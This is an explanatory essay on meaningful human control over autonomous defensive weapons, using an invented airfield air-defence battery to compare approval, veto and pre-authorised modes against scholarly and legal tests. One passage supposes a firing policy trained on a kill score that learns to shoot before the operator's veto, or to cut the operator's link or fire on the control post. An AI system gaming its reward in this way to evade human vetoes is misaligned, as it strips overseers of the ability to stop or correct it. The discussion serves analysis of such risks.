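# Meaningful human control and intervention thresholds for autonomous defensive weapons

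## Defensive weapons that fire without a human order

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without further human intervention. Many of those in service are defensive. They include ship guns, missile batteries and vehicle-mounted launchers that stop an incoming attack on a place, vehicle, ship or unit. The word "defensive" describes how people use the weapon and is not a legal category. Since 2014, government experts have met in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) to discuss how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons. Much of the debate concerns *meaningful human control*, the requirement that people have enough understanding, time and power over a weapon's use of force to direct it and answer for it. An *intervention threshold* specifies part of that requirement by setting the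 condition under which the system must stop and obtain a human decision before it fires.

Bell Laboratories and the MIT Radiation Laboratory invented the first automatic air defence system, the Mark 56, during the Second World War, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic or semi-automatic air defences. The *Ethical Autonomy Working Paper* (2015) counted only countries whose defences have a human-supervised autonomous mode for attacks that come too fast for a person to respond to each one, and found at least 30.

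### A battery at an airfield

In an invented case, a battery guards a military airfield. A radar and a camera feed a control post staffed by an operator and a commander. The battery has a rapid-fire gun with a range of 2 kilometres and interceptor missiles with a range of 10 kilometres. The enemy sends propeller drones at about 50 metres per second, cruise missiles at 250 and rockets at 500. Friendly helicopters, transport aircraft and the base's own surveillance drones use the same airspace. A village lies 3 kilometres east of the runway.

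One part of the battery, the classifier, is a learned system, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on data and not from hand-written rules. Engineers trained it on recorded radar tracks and camera images that people had labelled. For each new object, it outputs a probability for every category: drone, cruise missile, rocket, crewed aircraft and bird. Training ended before delivery, so the classifier does not change in the field. Lundgren and Wood (2026) argue in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that a weapon that kept learning during use almost certainly could not undergo the testing that militaries must complete before fielding it. The battery's other tasks, from predicting where an object will land to aiming the gun, use hand-written rules.

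If the radar detects a drone at 10 kilometres, the base has 200 seconds before impact. A cruise missile at the same distance leaves 40 seconds, and a rocket first detected at 5 kilometres leaves 10 seconds. The time to decide is shorter, because the interceptor needs some of those seconds to reach its target.

### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is one use of force against one target, from the decision to fire to its effect. The process leading up to it begins with detection, in which a radar sends out radio pulses and receives the reflections, most of which come from terrain, weather and birds. Software links successive reflections from one object into a track, a running record of the object's position, speed and presumed identity. On large systems, several sensors contribute to the same track. *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025) describes how Aegis, the US Navy's ship-based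 combat system, merges data from its sensors into a single track file.

The next steps are classification, which determines what kind of object it is, and identification, which determines whose it is. People often confuse the two. The airfield's classifier may correctly label a track as a small propeller drone, but the drone may still belong to the base. For identification, many missile systems use identification friend or foe (IFF), an electronic query to which friendly aircraft reply with a coded answer. SIPRI notes that in practice IFF can positively identify only friends. An object that does not reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Crews therefore also load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft into the system and mark out zones where it may safely fire.

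The next step is deciding whether to fire, with which weapon and at which track first. Close-in guns generally engage the most imminent threat first. Some control may remain after launch. Operators of Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence battery, can abort a missile in flight, according to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with the system for over 35 years. Gun crews cannot recall a burst once it is fired. Finally, the system or its crew assesses whether the shot destroyed the target. If it did not, the sequence returns to the decision whether to fire.

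The time from detection to launch can be very short. SIPRI puts it at 6 seconds for Rapier, then Britain's primary air defence missile.

### Approval, veto and pre-authorisation

Three operating modes differ in what a human does during that sequence. In *approval mode* the system fires only if a human says yes. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a UK parliamentary committee, Enemark calls this a "green-light" arrangement, with a built-in presumption against firing. In *veto mode* the system fires unless a human says no in time. In *pre-authorised mode* humans set the targets, area and period beforehand, and the system fires within those limits without a human decision on each shot. Military writers often describe these modes as having a human "in", "on" or "out of" the loop.

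| Step | Approval mode | Veto mode | Pre-authorised mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before activation | Commander sets limits and rules of engagement | Commander sets limits and rules of engagement | Commander makes the main decision here: targets, area, period |
| Detect and track | Operator monitors | Operator monitors | No human action needed |
| Classify and identify | Operator checks the label and adds outside information | Operator checks if time allows | System applies its labels unchecked |
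| Decide | Operator must say yes | Operator may say no before the deadline | No human decision on the shot |
| Fire | Operator may abort, if the weapon permits | Operator may abort, if the weapon permits | Crew can at most shut the system down |
| Assess | Operator approves any further shot | System fires again unless the operator objects | System fires again within its limits |

When a distracted operator does nothing, a battery in approval mode lets a rocket through, while one in veto mode shoots at whatever it has labelled hostile, which could be a helicopter.

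Veto mode also depends on the operator having enough time to check a track before the weapon must fire. Suppose the airfield's operator needs 8 seconds to check a track, and an interceptor needs 4 seconds to reach an incoming rocket. If the rocket arrives 10 seconds after detection, the battery must fire within 6 seconds, before the operator can finish checking. The operator still has a veto button, but against rockets the battery is in effect running on pre-authorisation.

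### The main families

Close-in guns are a ship's last layer of defence. The best known is Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that the US Navy first installed in 1980. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), Phalanx performs search, detection, evaluation, tracking, engagement and kill assessment by itself. SIPRI reports that the software checks whether an object is approaching and whether its predicted path ends at the defended point. The gun engages only objects whose speed lies between a lower and an upper limit, both of which the crew can adjust. None of these checks concerns who owns the object, and close-in guns rarely have identification friend or foe (IFF). The crew can override the gun manually, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). SIPRI assumes that such guns normally run in veto mode, in which they fire unless a human stops them, but too little public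 information exists on the rules for their use to confirm this.

Missile defences cover a wider area and leave more room for choice. On Aegis ships, operators select a weapon and the computer works out timing and intercept points. SIPRI reports that crews reserve the fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where a rocket will probably land and uses that to assess whether it is worth intercepting. SIPRI cites a Raytheon product page for this, so it is a manufacturer's account.

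Patriot is the best documented of these systems. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army’s Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, describes two modes. In semi-automatic mode, the computer classifies tracks, sends the identification friend or foe (IFF) query and recommends what to do, and a human operator makes the final decision. In automatic mode, the system carries out the whole process. According to the briefing, the Army no longer uses automatic mode because of past fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces), though the system still has it.

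This retreat from automation is hard to reconcile with Hawley's 2017 account. He wrote that engagements with ballistic missiles are too complex and too short for direct human participation, and need more automation than the semi-automatic mode provides. The Congressional Research Service does not explain how crews now manage without that automation. Crews may check much less before approving a shot at a ballistic missile than before approving one at an aircraft.

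Active protection systems defend a single vehicle. Trophy, an Israeli system, detects an incoming rocket or anti-tank missile and destroys it before it hits the tank. SIPRI cites an estimate that a system with a reaction time of 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if it is launched from at least 400 metres away. With a reaction time of half a millisecond, the minimum distance falls to 10 metres. These times are too short for a person to take part. SIPRI found that all 17 models it examined automate the full sequence, so they are pre-authorised by design. The crew can switch the system off. On an uncrewed vehicle, published details suggest that Trophy shuts down if it loses contact with its remote operator.

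Guns and interceptor drones now also defend against small drones. Some of the guns are adapted from older ones. The current Phalanx variant, for example, adds a camera-type sensor so that it can engage drones, helicopters and small boats. An interceptor drone is a small aircraft that flies out to ram another drone or explode beside it. A human may pilot it all the way, or onboard software may steer the final approach. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) discusses such "last mile targeting" as a use of AI in weapons that have only limited autonomy or have lost the link to their operators. The order to launch and the decision to strike can come a minute or more apart, and a defence may run each in a different mode.

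### Which functions are rules and which are learned

Wood and colleagues argue that debate about "AI" in general is unproductive, and that people should name the particular system and what it does. Enemark similarly points out that AI may perform one, some or all of a weapon's functions, and that humans must perform the rest. It is therefore useful to know which step in a defensive weapon's sequence relies on a trained model.

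The documented targeting logic of the older families is rule-based. Engineers wrote formulas for speed, trajectory and threat ranking, and SIPRI judged in 2017 that the operating principle had not changed since the Mark 56. Patriot fits this pattern. A contractor's engineer told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a US anti-missile system deployed briefly in the 1970s. The 2026 briefing to Congress says that Patriot classifies tracks autonomously, but it does not say whether any of that classification is now learned from data.

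Some defensive weapons now use machine learning to process sensor data. Watermolen, writing for the US Navy's Dahlgren warfare centre in June 2025, reports that it speeds up Aegis radar processing by filtering out environmental noise, and that this is particularly valuable against cheap drones, whose movements can be unpredictable. The report is official, but it comes from the centre's communications staff and includes no algorithm names or error rates. Watermolen does not claim that a learned component picks targets or orders fire.

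Even so, a learned filter at the first step can limit what the operator controls. A return that the filter discards never becomes a track, so the operator cannot approve or veto a shot at it. Noise that the filter lets through may appear on the display as a threat. Approval mode protects against neither error unless the operator has another source of information.

Designers also want learned functions later in the sequence because of drones. The old checks can identify a rocket by its speed and path, but a drone may fly as slowly as a bird and change course at will, so they are poor at telling the two apart. A classifier trained on images and radar signatures may do better. However, the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous weapons are already here* (2017) reported that the performance of recognition software fell rapidly as surroundings became more cluttered and the weather worsened. The software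 has improved a great deal since then, but establishing how much a given weapon has benefited requires test results, not just a maker's statement that its gun or interceptor is "AI-enabled".

### Why people judge defence more leniently

Even critics of autonomous weapons tend to be less concerned about these systems. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, notes that Phalanx and its Dutch counterpart Goalkeeper have raised far fewer legal and ethical concerns than other autonomous weapons. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, by the international campaign Stop Killer Robots, gives some of the reasons: older defensive weapons often stay in one place, near their human operator, and respond only to a fixed type of target. Those targets are mostly missiles and shells, which have nobody aboard.

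The other reason for letting these weapons fire without a human order is short warning time. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons 101*, from the Washington think tank Third Way, says that a rule requiring a human to fire every weapon would not work for Phalanx. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that Congress require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but exempts time-critical defensive systems. Without that exemption, the decision alone would take up nearly all of the 6 seconds that Rapier needs from detection to launch.

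These reasons are good, but they apply only in particular situations, and calling a weapon "defensive" does not guarantee that any of them applies. Warning time, for example, depends on the threat. The airfield battery has 10 seconds against a rocket and more than three minutes against a drone, so a blanket exemption would let it fire without a human order even when its crew has time to decide.

The targets are not always uncrewed either. The Navy's list of Phalanx targets includes aircraft and helicopters, and Patriot crews shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18 in 2003. Hawley blames part of the trouble on applying Safeguard's logic in a setting it didn't suit. Safeguard was meant for a nuclear exchange at the edge of space, where little else would be flying and commanders would accept great risk. Patriot works lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace, where misclassification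 and misidentification are much more likely. The airfield, with its own helicopters overhead, resembles Patriot's setting far more than Safeguard's.

A weapon assigned to a bounded area can also cause harm outside it. Interceptors can fly beyond the area, and many carry a seeker that searches for a target near the end of the flight. According to Hawley, the F-18 was lost because interference had produced a false missile track and the interceptor's seeker found the aircraft instead. Lundgren and Wood note that debris can fall on inhabited areas even when the weapon engages only objects. At the airfield, it could fall on the village. SIPRI sees the same concern in the difference between Phalanx and its land version, Centurion. Centurion engages only incoming projectiles, apparently because the risk of hitting the wrong thing is higher on land than at sea.

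The leniency depends on people being present. In *Critical Thinking with Paul Scharre*, a U.S. Army interview, the defence analyst rejects the argument that Aegis has already settled the question of full autonomy. A ship running Aegis in its most automatic setting has a crew aboard who can switch it off, and he thinks the same ship in the same setting without a crew would carry a vastly different risk. His point also applies to any unattended battery on land.

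### Three ways a weapon can turn on its own side

Accounts of weapons "turning on their operators" mix up three failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

In one kind of failure, the munition's steering fails after launch and it comes back toward the launcher, as a torpedo can when its rudder jams and it runs in a circle. A better classifier would not prevent this, because the target may have been correct and the fault is in the munition's flight or guidance.

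Fratricide results from mistaken identity. The munition flies where the system sends it, but the track belongs to a friend. This can happen even in a system with no learned component. At the airfield, it could happen if the classifier labelled a returning surveillance drone as an attacker, or if a helicopter's IFF reply failed and the operator accepted the battery's recommendation.

The remaining failure requires a system that learned how to act, and it results from what the training rewarded. Suppose engineers replaced the battery's hand-written firing rules with a policy trained in simulation, which scored one point for each attacker destroyed. In ten attacks, the simulated operator vetoes two shots out of caution. A policy that waits for the operator can score at most 8 points, while one that fires before the veto can arrive can score 10. Training will favour the second policy unless the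 scoring penalises firing early. If the simulation also allowed the policy to cut the operator's link or fire on the control post, and doing so did not lower the score, training could favour those actions for the same reason. This would require no hostility towards the operator, because preventing the vetoes would be enough to raise the score.

The airfield battery as described cannot fail in this last way, because its classifier outputs probabilities but controls nothing, and the rules that fire the weapons are not trained to maximize a score. A later upgrade that also trained the firing logic would expose the battery to this failure, even if the operator's screen and buttons stayed the same. In the current design, the classifier can still mislabel a friendly helicopter, and the interceptors can still go astray.

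## What counts as meaningful human control

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing for the CCW talks by Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36, gives the two premises behind it. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any real sense. Placing a human in the firing sequence is therefore not enough, and any definition has to specify what that human must know and do.

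The airfield battery in pre-authorised mode is a hard case because nobody decides on individual shots. Its commander can use that mode in different ways. In a *night setting*, the battery may fire from 22:00 to 06:00 on any track within 10 kilometres that the classifier labels as a drone, cruise missile or rocket, while friendly aircraft keep flying. In a *barrage setting*, the commander receives a warning of rocket fire, clears friendly aircraft from the sky, then lets the battery fire for ten minutes at rockets only.

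### Information, a deliberate act and someone to answer for it

Lena Trabucco, a scholar of international law, sets out Article 36's original elements of meaningful human control in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system proposes a given object as a target, the mission's aims and the weapon's effects. A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

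Roff and Moyes expanded this list. They want technology that is predictable and reliable, that fails gracefully, and that lets an operator find out why it acted as it did. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context. A human must start the process while that information is still relevant, and there must be some means of timely intervention. A person, another system or a process may intervene, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Identifiable people must also know in advance that they will face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

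At the airfield, a rule that cancels a shot when the track returns a friendly IFF reply would count as timely intervention, even though no person takes part. But no such rule can replace the human decision that begins the attack, or the information behind it. The night setting fails here because the decision to let the battery fire relies on the flight schedule as the commander knew it at 22:00. By 04:00 that information is six hours old, and an unscheduled medical helicopter may be on its way in.

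Whether the barrage setting gives humans meaningful control depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes hold that a weapon may not move from one attack to the next without a human order, and that a human at the tactical level must make a legal judgement about each attack. The battery's commander is at that level. But if every interception is an attack, the setting fails this test, because one order to fire at twenty rockets covers twenty attacks. If the whole barrage is a single attack, the setting passes, because the commander made one decision, on fresh information, about one kind of threat.

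Roff and Moyes concede that one attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that nobody has settled how far apart in space or time those uses can be. They also warn that the more broadly people define an attack, the less a commander can know about what will happen during it. On that reasoning, it is defensible to treat ten minutes of rocket fire as a single attack, but not an eight-hour night.

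Trabucco objects to each of Article 36's original elements. She argues that the law already requires the information, that requiring a positive human act for every engagement loses the speed that makes autonomy useful, and that accountability comes after the event and does not change how the system behaves. Her objection about speed is strong for rockets, which leave the operator too little time to check a track, but weak for drones, which leave plenty. Her objection about accountability overlooks its effect before an engagement, because a commander who expects to be held accountable for shooting down a helicopter by mistake has a reason to clear the airspace before switching the battery on.

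Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a looser test in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015). Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon, and they must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and its operators trained, so that they can control it effectively. The test does not require a separate decision on each target. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020) quote Horowitz and Scharre's objection that stricter views ignore "the reality of warfare" and the weapons that militaries have long accepted.

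The barrage setting passes this test if the crew has trained on the battery and testers have measured its performance against rockets. The night setting can pass too, if the flight schedule is reliable and the tests covered drones and helicopters in the dark. An unscheduled helicopter would still be in danger, but the commander would have made an informed decision about that risk.

### Too vague, and two meanings at once

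Masoud Zamani argues in *How Meaningful is “Meaningful Human Control” in LAWS Regulation?* (Lieber Institute, 2025) that the term has not yet produced a clear and enforceable standard for lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). The United States similarly objects to the word "control" and prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment".

For Roff and Moyes, "meaningful" marks a line that negotiators still have to draw, and where they draw it will be a political choice. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021), in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, see a constructive side to the ambiguity, since states that cannot agree on what makes a weapon autonomous may still agree on what people must do with it. This is a fair defence of the term in diplomacy, but it is little help to an officer who has to set a battery's limits.

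A list in the UN Secretary-General's 2024 report, which Zamani summarises, is more practical. According to the states that contributed, humans should keep:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with the law
- the ability to exercise judgement to the extent that humanitarian law requires
- the power to limit the types of task and target
- the power to limit duration, area and scale of use
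- the power to change the system's mission
- the power to interrupt or deactivate it

An inspector could check the battery against most of these items in an afternoon. Zamani points out that the item on judgement leaves open how much judgement the law requires, which the list should have specified. The list also contains no quantities. A commander who can limit the battery's operating time has the required power, whether the limit is ten minutes or eight hours.

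Zamani also argues that the term changed its meaning within the paper that introduced it. Article 36 first asked the British government to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", which is a duty on the people who use weapons. It then asked the government not to develop systems that "could undertake attacks without meaningful human control", which comes close to defining a forbidden class of weapon. If control is a duty, compliance at the airfield depends on how the commander uses the battery on a given night. If it defines a class, the battery falls into that class as soon as engineers install a pre-authorised mode, even if no crew ever selects it, and Phalanx probably would too.

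Only the duty is useful to someone who has to set limits. Someone applying it judges a weapon in a particular setting, so the same battery can pass in one setting and fail in another.

### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, gives an account of control that does not require a human to act at any particular moment. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, explain that the account builds on a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a mechanism that is the person's own and responds to reasons for and against acting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapted the theory to systems made up of people and machines, and arrived at two conditions for meaningful human control.

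*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons. The Lieber Institute article quotes a formulation in which the system's behaviour should "covary with moral reasons of a human agent". One way to check this would be to change one fact that gives the commander a reason to fire or to hold fire, keep everything else the same, and see whether the battery's behaviour changes.

*Tracing* means that the system's acts lead back to at least one designer or user who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for it.

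In the night setting, the commander wants to stop attacks on the base, spare friendly aircraft and keep debris off the village. Suppose a drone is approaching and the battery is about to fire.

1. Replace the drone with a bird. The classifier's label changes and the battery holds fire.
2. Replace it with a friendly helicopter. The helicopter answers the IFF query and the battery holds fire.
3. Break the helicopter's transponder. The classifier still labels the track as a crewed aircraft, which the commander has not authorised as a target, so the battery holds fire.
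4. Bring back the drone, but move the interception point above the village. The battery fires as before, because none of its rules concerns where the debris will land.

The battery therefore fails the tracking condition on one of the commander's reasons. Engineers could add a rule that predicts where debris will fall, or the commander could close the sector over the village. Either change would let the battery pass in all four cases, even though nobody supervises its shots. It would also satisfy the tracing condition if the commander has seen the test results, knows how often the classifier mistakes a helicopter for a drone, and accepts responsibility for such mistakes.

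Approval mode can fail to provide meaningful human control. If an operator approves every recommendation within two seconds, the battery fires in exactly the same cases as it would without an operator, and the operator's reasons for holding back have no effect.

Both conditions are harder to meet than the example suggests. Tracing fails when knowledge is divided, for example when the engineers know the classifier's error rates and the commander knows the airfield, but nobody knows both. Tracking is difficult to prove for a learned component, because testers can vary only the facts they think of. The classifier responds to patterns in images and radar returns, which usually but not always match the facts the commander cares about. Amoroso and Tamburrini cite image classifiers that mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles when researchers tested them with adversarial examples.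 A battery that passed all four checks might still fire on a helicopter with an unusual load slung beneath it.

### Three roles and five levels

Amoroso and Tamburrini derive three roles that the human must fill from the reasons for wanting a human involved at all. As a *fail-safe actor*, the human prevents a malfunction from causing an attack on civilians or excessive harm to them. This matters even if the machine is better on average, because it makes different kinds of mistakes from people, including some a person would easily catch. As an *accountability attractor*, the human has enough control for a court to hold someone criminally responsible. As a *moral agency enactor*, the human ensures that a moral agent makes the decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

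The role of accountability attractor addresses a legal concern. A conviction for a war crime requires intent or knowledge. If the classifier makes a bizarre error, the commander, the programmer and the manufacturer can all plead that nobody could have foreseen it. The two argue that state compensation would not solve this, because it repairs harm but does not condemn a person's conduct as criminal law does.

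They use a condition from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich to show when the plea would succeed. A commander controls an outcome if there is an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, giving it produces the outcome and withholding it does not. Here, the outcome is that the battery destroys the incoming weapons and hits no aircraft. During a ten-minute barrage with no aircraft in the area, the commander can be fairly confident that the situation resembles those in which the battery was tested. Over eight hours of mixed air traffic, that confidence is much harder to justify.

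For degrees of control, the Amoroso and Tamburrini review adapts a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | Division of work | Battery's mode |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | A human selects the targets and starts any attack | None |
| L2 | A program suggests alternative targets and a human chooses | None |
| L3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve | Approval |
| L4 | A program selects and engages, and a human can override or abort | Veto |
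| L5 | A program selects and attacks, on goals that humans set beforehand | Pre-authorised |

The default for every weapon is L1 or L2, unless states have agreed on an exception. Approval mode therefore gives the human less control than the default requires. The two scholars think that someone who only accepts or rejects a machine's choice is too prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it adequately.

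Exceptions are if-then rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon attacks and why, where it operates, and how it works. The scheme allows L4 for a weapon that has an exclusively defensive function, attacks only objects and operates in a sufficiently structured environment. The review names Phalanx and Iron Dome as candidates, because full human control over each of their targeting decisions would create a serious security risk. Trophy also qualifies, except where many civilians are present. Learned decision-making favours stricter control, so the battery's classifier weighs against allowing it L4.

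L5 is unacceptable unless limits on space and time are so tight that every targeting decision can reliably be attributed to a human. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept a salvo of guided munitions at a specific line of tanks, since the operator has already identified the tanks. They consider the British Brimstone missile's autonomous mode, in which it searches for targets inside a box the operator has drawn, a borderline case and reject it. They add that an early version of Brimstone with only this mode did not fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan, and that the Royal Air Force urgently had it modified to let a person pick the target with a laser.

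The night setting clearly fails. The barrage setting probably fails too, because the commander authorises fire before the rockets appear, which makes it more like Brimstone's box than the line of tanks. The scheme would put the battery in veto mode instead. But the operator has no time to veto fire against rockets, so the switch would raise the battery from L5 to L4 without changing which rockets it shoots at.

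The levels specify who can stop a shot, but not whether that person has time to do so. Amoroso and Tamburrini recognise this problem in offensive weapons that act at superhuman speed, where human supervision can leave only the illusion of control. Defensive weapons are at least as fast, so the veto does very little to justify the exception for rockets, which has to rest on the nature of the target and the surroundings.

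### Where the exception meets crewed aircraft

Amoroso and Tamburrini defend Phalanx as a shield against incoming shells and missiles. But Phalanx can also fire at crewed aircraft, and their scheme groups crewed vehicles with human combatants, not uninhabited objects. The exception can therefore cover Phalanx when its crew has set it to engage missiles, but not when it fires at crewed aircraft such as attack helicopters. That use needs at least L3, and even L3 is acceptable only where no civilians are present, such as on the high seas or in a desert.

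Taking crewed aircraft off the list of authorised targets does not fully solve the problem, because a weapon acts on data from its sensors and software, which can be wrong. A rule allowing fire only at missiles would have permitted the Patriot launch that destroyed the F-18, because the system was reacting to a false missile track.

The airfield faces the same difficulty every night. Suppose the classifier labels one helicopter flight in 1,000 as a drone, and helicopters make 20 flights a day. The battery would mistake a friendly helicopter for a drone about once every 50 days. IFF would prevent most of those shots, but it would not prevent a shot at a helicopter with a broken transponder.

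Rockets are different because they fly at 500 metres per second, faster than any helicopter or transport aircraft. A minimum target speed of 400 metres per second would therefore protect both kinds of aircraft, whatever the classifier's output. Some fighter jets can fly that fast, so the commander would still have to keep them away. A speed threshold cannot separate the other threats from crewed aircraft, since a cruise missile at 250 metres per second is about as fast as an airliner at cruising speed, and a drone at 50 metres per second is no faster than a helicopter. The anti-materiel exception is sound when a simple physical measurement separates the authorised targets from anything that carries people, but much weaker when the separation depends on a learned label.

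### Locating control in orders

If nobody can usefully intervene in the last few seconds, humans might have to exercise control earlier. Trabucco argues that debate has concentrated too much on the operator, and looks for human judgement in design and operational planning as well. Engineers who choose the classifier's categories and planners who place a battery near a village both influence every later shot.

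In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing "control" with "command". They note that the CCW's expert group has also changed its wording, to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Their model is mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, the limits and the acceptable risk, and subordinates decide how to achieve the aim. A machine would likewise act on its own within the commander's intent. They argue that direct control depends on communication links that an enemy will jam, and that it slows the machine down when speed was the reason for using it. They credit the term "meaningful human command" to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who proposed "advance control directives" modelled on the instructions patients leave about their future medical care.

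Hepworth and colleagues give the example of an uncrewed vehicle evacuating a wounded soldier. The commander orders it to report back if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle's message fails to get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards. They present this as mission command working as it should.

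The example is a warning for weapons because an interceptor's strike on a helicopter cannot be undone. The vehicle exceeded its limit when it lost contact, but it could still have turned back if the commander had disagreed. Hepworth and colleagues also accept that the mutual trust that mission command relies on does not apply to machines.

Both battery settings would count as meaningful human command if the orders covered friendly traffic, the village and what to do when communications fail. The drawback is that accountability is tied less directly to any one person, because Hepworth and colleagues place it in the team and the military unit. Amoroso and Tamburrini want an individual whom a court could convict. They had already criticised a similar Dutch position, under which commanders exercise control when they plan an attack. They argued that a state cannot reliably protect civilians if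 its agents cannot influence events after launch.

The case against "control" also does not apply to every version of the idea. Hepworth and colleagues define control as direct oversight of a system's actions with the ability to intervene, and object that this defeats the purpose of autonomy. Horowitz and Scharre's test does not require such oversight, and neither does tracking. The term "control" already covered much of what the new term offers.

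### Should a human decide even if the machine does better?

The case for human control has so far rested largely on concerns about weapons making errors and about who would be to blame. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) set both concerns aside. They assume that autonomous weapons could obey the laws of war at least as well as people do, and argue that a human should still be able to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement.

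Shany and Shereshevsky begin by noting that the law permits soldiers to attack legitimate targets but never obliges them to. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell did not shoot an enemy who was running along a trench half-dressed and holding up his trousers, though the law allowed it. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky base their case on the outcome staying open rather than on compassion, since soldiers also act from anger and cruelty. They argue that an open outcome preserves the attacker's agency and the target's hope, and that both people lose part of their human dignity when machines apply all the force the law permits.

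The opposing view is that the laws of war exist to reduce suffering, so a weapon that reduces it further should be lawful and perhaps obligatory. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the roboticist Ronald Arkin hoped that machines without fear or anger would respect those laws better than soldiers do. Critics of the dignity argument also ask what separates a soldier's decision to fire from the decisions of the people who programmed and deployed the weapon. Shany and Shereshevsky concede that a dramatic reduction in harm could outweigh their argument, and that a machine that could imitate human restraint would weaken it.

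When the targets are rockets, the argument against requiring a considered human choice for each shot is much stronger than the argument for it. If ten rockets were heading for the base's living quarters, the operator could not finish checking any of them before the deadline to fire, so the requirement would let all ten through. It would have no offsetting benefit, because a rocket has nobody aboard to spare.

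An enemy helicopter flying at 70 metres per second, by contrast, needs more than two minutes to cover 10 kilometres. The pilot may turn back, or the aircraft may be damaged and trying to land, and a person who notices this can hold fire. Taking a few seconds to look adds almost no risk for the defenders. The freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect is real in this case, and a weapon's accuracy is not a reason to give it up, because a perfectly accurate battery would still kill the pilot.

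With drones, the case for a human depends on accuracy. A drone has nobody aboard, but the classifier may misidentify a friendly helicopter as one. The claim that more accurate defence saves lives needs evidence that the battery is more accurate in this airspace, with this traffic. The battery alone should also be compared with the battery plus an operator who has three minutes to look at the camera image, since the combination may well be more accurate.

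### A checklist

Most of the tests lead to the same practical questions about a weapon in pre-authorised mode:

- Did an identifiable person choose this mode for this place and period, knowing what the weapon would do?
- Will that person's information still be true when the weapon fires?
- Have testers measured how the weapon behaves with the threats and the friendly traffic it will meet?
- Will someone who understood the risk answer for a wrong shot?

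The tests diverge over whether a decision made beforehand can count as control over a later shot.

| Test | Night setting: all threats, eight hours | Barrage setting: rockets only, ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36 (2013) | Fails: no human act starts each attack | Passes only if the whole barrage is one attack |
| Roff and Moyes | Fails: the commander's information goes out of date | Passes only if the whole barrage is one attack |
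| Horowitz and Scharre | Can pass, with a reliable flight schedule and relevant tests | Passes, with a trained crew and relevant tests |
| Tracking and tracing | Can pass, once the battery's limits protect the village | Can pass, on the same condition |
| Amoroso and Tamburrini | Fails | Probably fails; veto mode could pass if states agreed |
| Hepworth and colleagues | Passes, if the orders cover friendly traffic and lost communications | Passes, on the same condition |
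| Shany and Shereshevsky | Fails: nobody can intervene in the targeting decision | Fails, though the lives saved could outweigh this |

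## What current law and policy require of defensive systems

The tests of meaningful human control are proposals by scholars and campaigners, so the airfield's commander could fail most of them without breaking a law. The commander is bound by international humanitarian law, which governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. A US commander would also have to follow a Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons, but that is policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite or waive. In September 2026, the CCW's expert group agreed on rules that create no legal duties of their own. In November, states gave themselves two more years to draw up an instrument, without settling whether it will be legally binding.

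### Duties of the people who plan and decide

The main written rules are in the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary, "whether in offence or in defence". A crew that fires on an enemy aircraft over its own runway is therefore carrying out an attack and is bound by the rules on attacks.

The protocol requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. When choosing weapons and methods, they must take all feasible precautions to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must refrain from attacking if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.

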